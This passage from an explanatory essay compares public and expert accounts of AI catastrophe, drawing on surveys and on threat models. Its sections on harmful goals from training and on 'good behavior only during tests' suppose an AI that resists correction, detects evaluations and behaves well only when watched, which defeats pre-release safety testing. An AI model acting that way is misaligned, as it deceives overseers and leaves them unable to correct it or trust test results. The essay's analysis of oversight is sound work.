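Experts can be as vague as anyone else. One researcher answered "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" without explaining what would cause this or how it would happen. Many others wrote about "misuse", but Karanam found that few described a particular case, and it was often unclear who would misuse AI or whether they would do so deliberately.

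### Which arguments specialists know and accept

In 2023 it became common to compare experts by their "P(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some put it near zero and others at 99%. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people who study or build AI, most of them academics, to find the beliefs behind such differences.

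Their answers formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a tool that would have no goals of its own and that its owners could switch off, while people in the other expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. The table shows how many agreed with some of the statements.

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
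| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |

77% of respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that these risks are overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent because a risk can be real but smaller than some people claim.

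Many specialists didn't know the arguments they were being asked about. One of these is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. An AI system that runs a warehouse can't run it after someone has turned it off. In Field's survey, 63% had never heard of the term or knew only the name, and 21% knew it fairly well or better. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.)

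People who knew the arguments tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. Learning the arguments may have worried them, or they may have read about the subject because they were already worried.

Field tested the first explanation by giving each person one of four short passages at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, whichever passage people read. But only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 per passage, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

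Only about 10% of the people Field emailed took part, and most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship program, so the percentages are rough. But they are still good evidence that someone can be an expert on AI without knowing the main arguments about how it could go badly wrong.

### Five mechanisms that public accounts seem to leave out

Experts with a detailed threat model often rely on mechanisms that rarely appear in public answers. Pew coded why people see AI as risky, Elsey and Moss coded what people think could end humanity, and Rethink Priorities coded why people reject a warning about extinction. We can't tell from these studies how rare the five mechanisms below are, because none of the main codes is specifically about any of them. People may not have mentioned these mechanisms, or coders may have put answers that did in a broader category.

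#### Engineered pathogens

In this threat model, a small group wants to kill a very large number of people but lacks the scientific training. AI provides some of the missing expertise. A contagious disease spreads by itself, so a few people could do as much harm as an army.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an April 2026 statement by an international group of experts, who warned that AI's progress in tasks such as pathogen design was lowering the expertise needed for misuse. RAND researchers found engineered diseases a more plausible means of extinction than nuclear weapons.

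Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons, according to Bengio and colleagues. Safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, and developers can't recall these models after releasing them. It is still unclear how much the need for materials and equipment would hold an attacker back.

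Some of the 37% who named pandemics in the British survey may have imagined an AI-designed disease, but the results can't show how many. Pew's examples of malicious use were scams and hacking. Engineered pathogens therefore seem uncommon in public accounts of AI, though nobody has counted how often people mention them.

#### Harmful goals from training

Stories about rebellious machines often don't explain why the machine turns on people. Experts who worry about this look for the cause in training. Developers have a modern AI system attempt many tasks, score the results and adjust the connections inside it to make high scores more likely. They don't write its goals line by line. Training strengthens whatever produces high scores, which may differ from what the developers wanted.

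Suppose a company scores a customer-service system by how many complaints it closes. The system might learn to solve people's problems, or it might learn to score just as well by wearing people down until they give up. A much more capable system with a wrong goal could do far more damage. According to the instrumental convergence argument, it might also resist correction, because correction would interfere with its goal.

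The main objection is that a system can respond badly to a score without having lasting goals or planning to protect them. The 37% in Field's survey who expected AI to remain a tool would presumably raise this objection.

Pew's codes for AI taking over and for lack of control record the outcome but not this cause. One participant in the Rethink Priorities study rejected the extinction warning partly because they couldn't see why AI would want people extinct. The training argument is meant to explain why it might.

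#### Good behavior only during tests

Developers test AI systems before release, but a test is useful only if the system behaves much the same way afterward. A system that behaves well only when it detects a test would still pass.

An AI system could also behave differently in tests than in real use, for different reasons. It might have a goal, recognize the test and behave well so that nobody changes the goal. Or it might have no plan and simply have learned to act one way in situations that look like tests and another way elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and also find loopholes in tests. This could let dangerous abilities go unnoticed, but it doesn't show that the models are hiding harmful goals.

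No major public survey has a coding category for this idea, but people can evidently grasp it. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, participants trusted safety testing less after reading articles about the dangers of AI.

#### AI speeding up AI research

AI systems can help write the software and run the experiments that lead to better AI systems. If the better systems help even more, progress could speed up with each generation.

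Suppose a company needs 12 months to develop one generation, and each generation cuts the time for the next by a third. The second takes 8 months and the third a little over 5. Added together, all the later generations and the first would take

12 ÷ (1 − 2/3) = 36 months

however many there were. Nobody expects real research to follow this formula for long. If experiments take up three months of every cycle and AI can't shorten them, no generation can take less than three months. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, with AI research by AI as their example of what might cause the acceleration.

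The public often worries about how fast AI is developing. Most Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought it was developing too fast, and a man in Pew's survey feared that society couldn't regulate it in time. But public accounts seem to leave out why development might suddenly become much faster. In the University College London survey, only 1.6% of researchers named the speed of development as their main worry.

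#### Competition that erodes caution

Suppose two companies are competing for a market worth $10 billion, and each must decide whether to spend six weeks on a safety test. If both run the test, they earn $5 billion each. If only one does, the other releases first and earns $8 billion, leaving $2 billion for the company that tested. If neither does, they again earn $5 billion each. Whatever its rival does, a company earns $3 billion more by skipping the test, so both skip it. They earn no more than if both had run it, and the public gets two untested products.

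Saeri and colleagues make the same point about real developers. A company that slows down bears the disadvantage itself, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else. A law requiring both companies to run the test would solve the problem in the example, but rival countries have no common government to pass such a law.

People know that companies and countries are competing over AI, but some, such as the Republicans who stressed competing with China, may see winning as the goal. Researchers seldom name competition as their main worry either. In the University College London survey, 0.2% named international rivalry and 3.2% named companies' pursuit of profit.

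Competition and faster AI research may be missing from public answers partly because neither is a catastrophe in itself. They make other pathways more likely by making people less cautious or leaving them less time. Someone asked to describe a catastrophe has little reason to mention them.

### How closely the pathways match

The next table compares the usual public version of each pathway with the nearest expert model. "Point of failure" means the reason people or safeguards don't stop the harm. A match is partial if the two versions overlap or the public one is vague. There is no match if the public version leaves that part out or has something different. The marks are rough judgments, because no large survey has coded people's full accounts of an AI catastrophe.

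| Public pathway | Nearest expert model | Actor | Means | Speed | Point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People use AI to harm others | Misuse for cyberattacks or engineered pathogens | Close | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Robots turn on people | Loss of control over AI with harmful goals | Close | Partial | Partial | No match |
| AI launches nuclear weapons | False warnings or bad advice to leaders | Partial | Close | Close | Partial |
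| AI takes most jobs | People lose their economic and political bargaining power | Close | Close | Close | No match |
| Governments watch everyone | A lasting dictatorship that AI helps enforce | Close | Partial | Partial | No match |
| People can't tell true from false | Mass persuasion and loss of a shared reality | Close | Close | Close | Partial |
| People forget how to do things | Reliance on AI that people can no longer check | Close | Close | Close | Partial |

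The public and experts mostly agree on who or what acts in each pathway. The main exception is nuclear war, where the public usually imagines an AI deciding to launch the weapons, while many specialists worry more about a president who believes the AI's output.

The public and expert versions differ more on means. In the robot story, AI attacks openly, whereas in the expert version it could act through other computers and people. The expert version would also unfold more slowly, with a long quiet stage before any open attack. For surveillance, the expert version adds AI that carries out orders when the police won't.

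The last column has no close matches. The robot story doesn't explain why the engineers noticed nothing, but training and testing provide a reason. The unemployment story usually ends with the lost jobs and leaves out the later loss of bargaining power that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes.

The loss of human ability comes closer to expert threat models, because the skill people lose may be the one they need to catch a mistake, as at the waterworks. Bengio and colleagues describe a larger version, in which people become so bad at making decisions that they can't supervise AI in critical industries, but they call such effects on whole societies highly speculative. The evidence so far concerns individuals. In one experiment they cite, with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

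### What people notice when a chatbot fails

People might be able to name the point of failure if a survey gave them a concrete situation. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) did this for everyday failures in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*. They asked 960 Americans to imagine using a fictional chatbot called Waso. Each person read one of 24 short scenarios, such as asking Waso for nut-free recipes because a friend with an allergy is coming to dinner.

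Half the participants, on average, read only the situation and had to say what might go wrong. The others also read what went wrong. In this case, Waso suggested a recipe containing a cereal with nuts. Both groups then described a possible consequence.

Li and colleagues recruited eight specialists in responsible AI to independently check what each scenario illustrated. Four of them judged each scenario. In 21 of the 24, at least three agreed with the research team's explanation of the failure, and the team discussed the other three scenarios again. The experts didn't rank the risks, so the study can't show whether the public and experts worry about the same things.

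People named many more kinds of harm in response to the scenarios than to a general question. When explaining their overall opinion of AI's impact, they most often mentioned job losses (12.8%), environmental damage (11.6%) and loss of creativity or critical thinking (10.4%). When given a scenario, they also mentioned injuries, lost money, legal trouble and trouble at work. Those who read only the situation tended to name the same consequences as those who read about the failure, so they could foresee a danger such as a bad recipe without having it explained.

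When asked what could go wrong, 27.8% of respondents mentioned poor or unsatisfactory answers and 26.7% mentioned made-up information. Few mentioned problems that begin with the developer, such as collecting people's data without permission or failing to explain what a system can't do. Li and colleagues think people mostly notice the failures they experience as users.

The same explanation could apply to catastrophe. A system acquires its goals during training, and developers usually test it before the public sees it, so few users would observe either problem. But this is only an analogy, because all the scenarios were about ordinary failures. The participants were also unusually familiar with the technology: 93% had used generative AI. And most scenarios cast the reader as the user, which made readers unlikely to think of malicious use.

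### Whether the public is simply uninformed

Public ignorance probably explains some of the missing mechanisms, since few people have had any reason to learn how developers train an AI system. But many experts don't know or accept the same arguments either. A member of the public may wonder why nobody could just shut off the computer, and experts disagree about this too. In Field's survey, about a third of the experts thought people could always turn off an AI system that behaved badly.

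Expert judgments also give some support to the public's priorities. Most Americans in the Quinnipiac poll worried more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own, and weapons and cyberattacks were the experts' most common top concern. False information and concentrated power also ranked high in the Delphi study. The experts put the chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment at 11%, even with practical measures in place.

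The public and experts differ most on the loss of human abilities. It was the most common reason people gave in Pew's survey, but the experts ranked overreliance and unsafe use only 20th of 24 risks by severity. That risk came eighth when they chose the ones that worried them most, so they took it more seriously than the severity ranking suggests. Some of the remaining gap may be because many people in Pew's survey were thinking of a gradual decline, which would never meet the experts' threshold for a catastrophe.

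Short answers also make people look less knowledgeable than they are. If the researcher who wrote about "rogue AI taking over" had given Pew that answer, the coder would have recorded a fear of AI takeover but learned nothing about the reasoning behind it. Someone who has studied AI training for years can write the same four words as someone who has seen one film. The Waso study suggests that people reveal much more in response to a good scenario than to a general question.

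The missing mechanisms still matter because voters and politicians who don't know why the usual safeguards might fail can choose the wrong remedy for a real danger, whether or not experts are confused too.

A law requiring every powerful AI system to pass an independent safety test before release would probably be popular, since 86% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll supported independent safety standards. If a system did nothing dangerous in 1,000 simulated tasks, the usual statistical rule would let inspectors be about 95% confident that it would behave dangerously in fewer than 3 in every 1,000 such tasks.

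Passing simulated tests is evidence of how a system will behave in real use only if it treats real tasks the way it treats simulated ones. If it can recognize the simulation and behaves differently there, 1,000 passes are no better evidence than one. The system could then go on sale with a government certificate, which might lead its owners to watch it less closely. A legislator who knew this could still vote for the test, but would also have a reason to fund inspectors to keep checking the system after its release.
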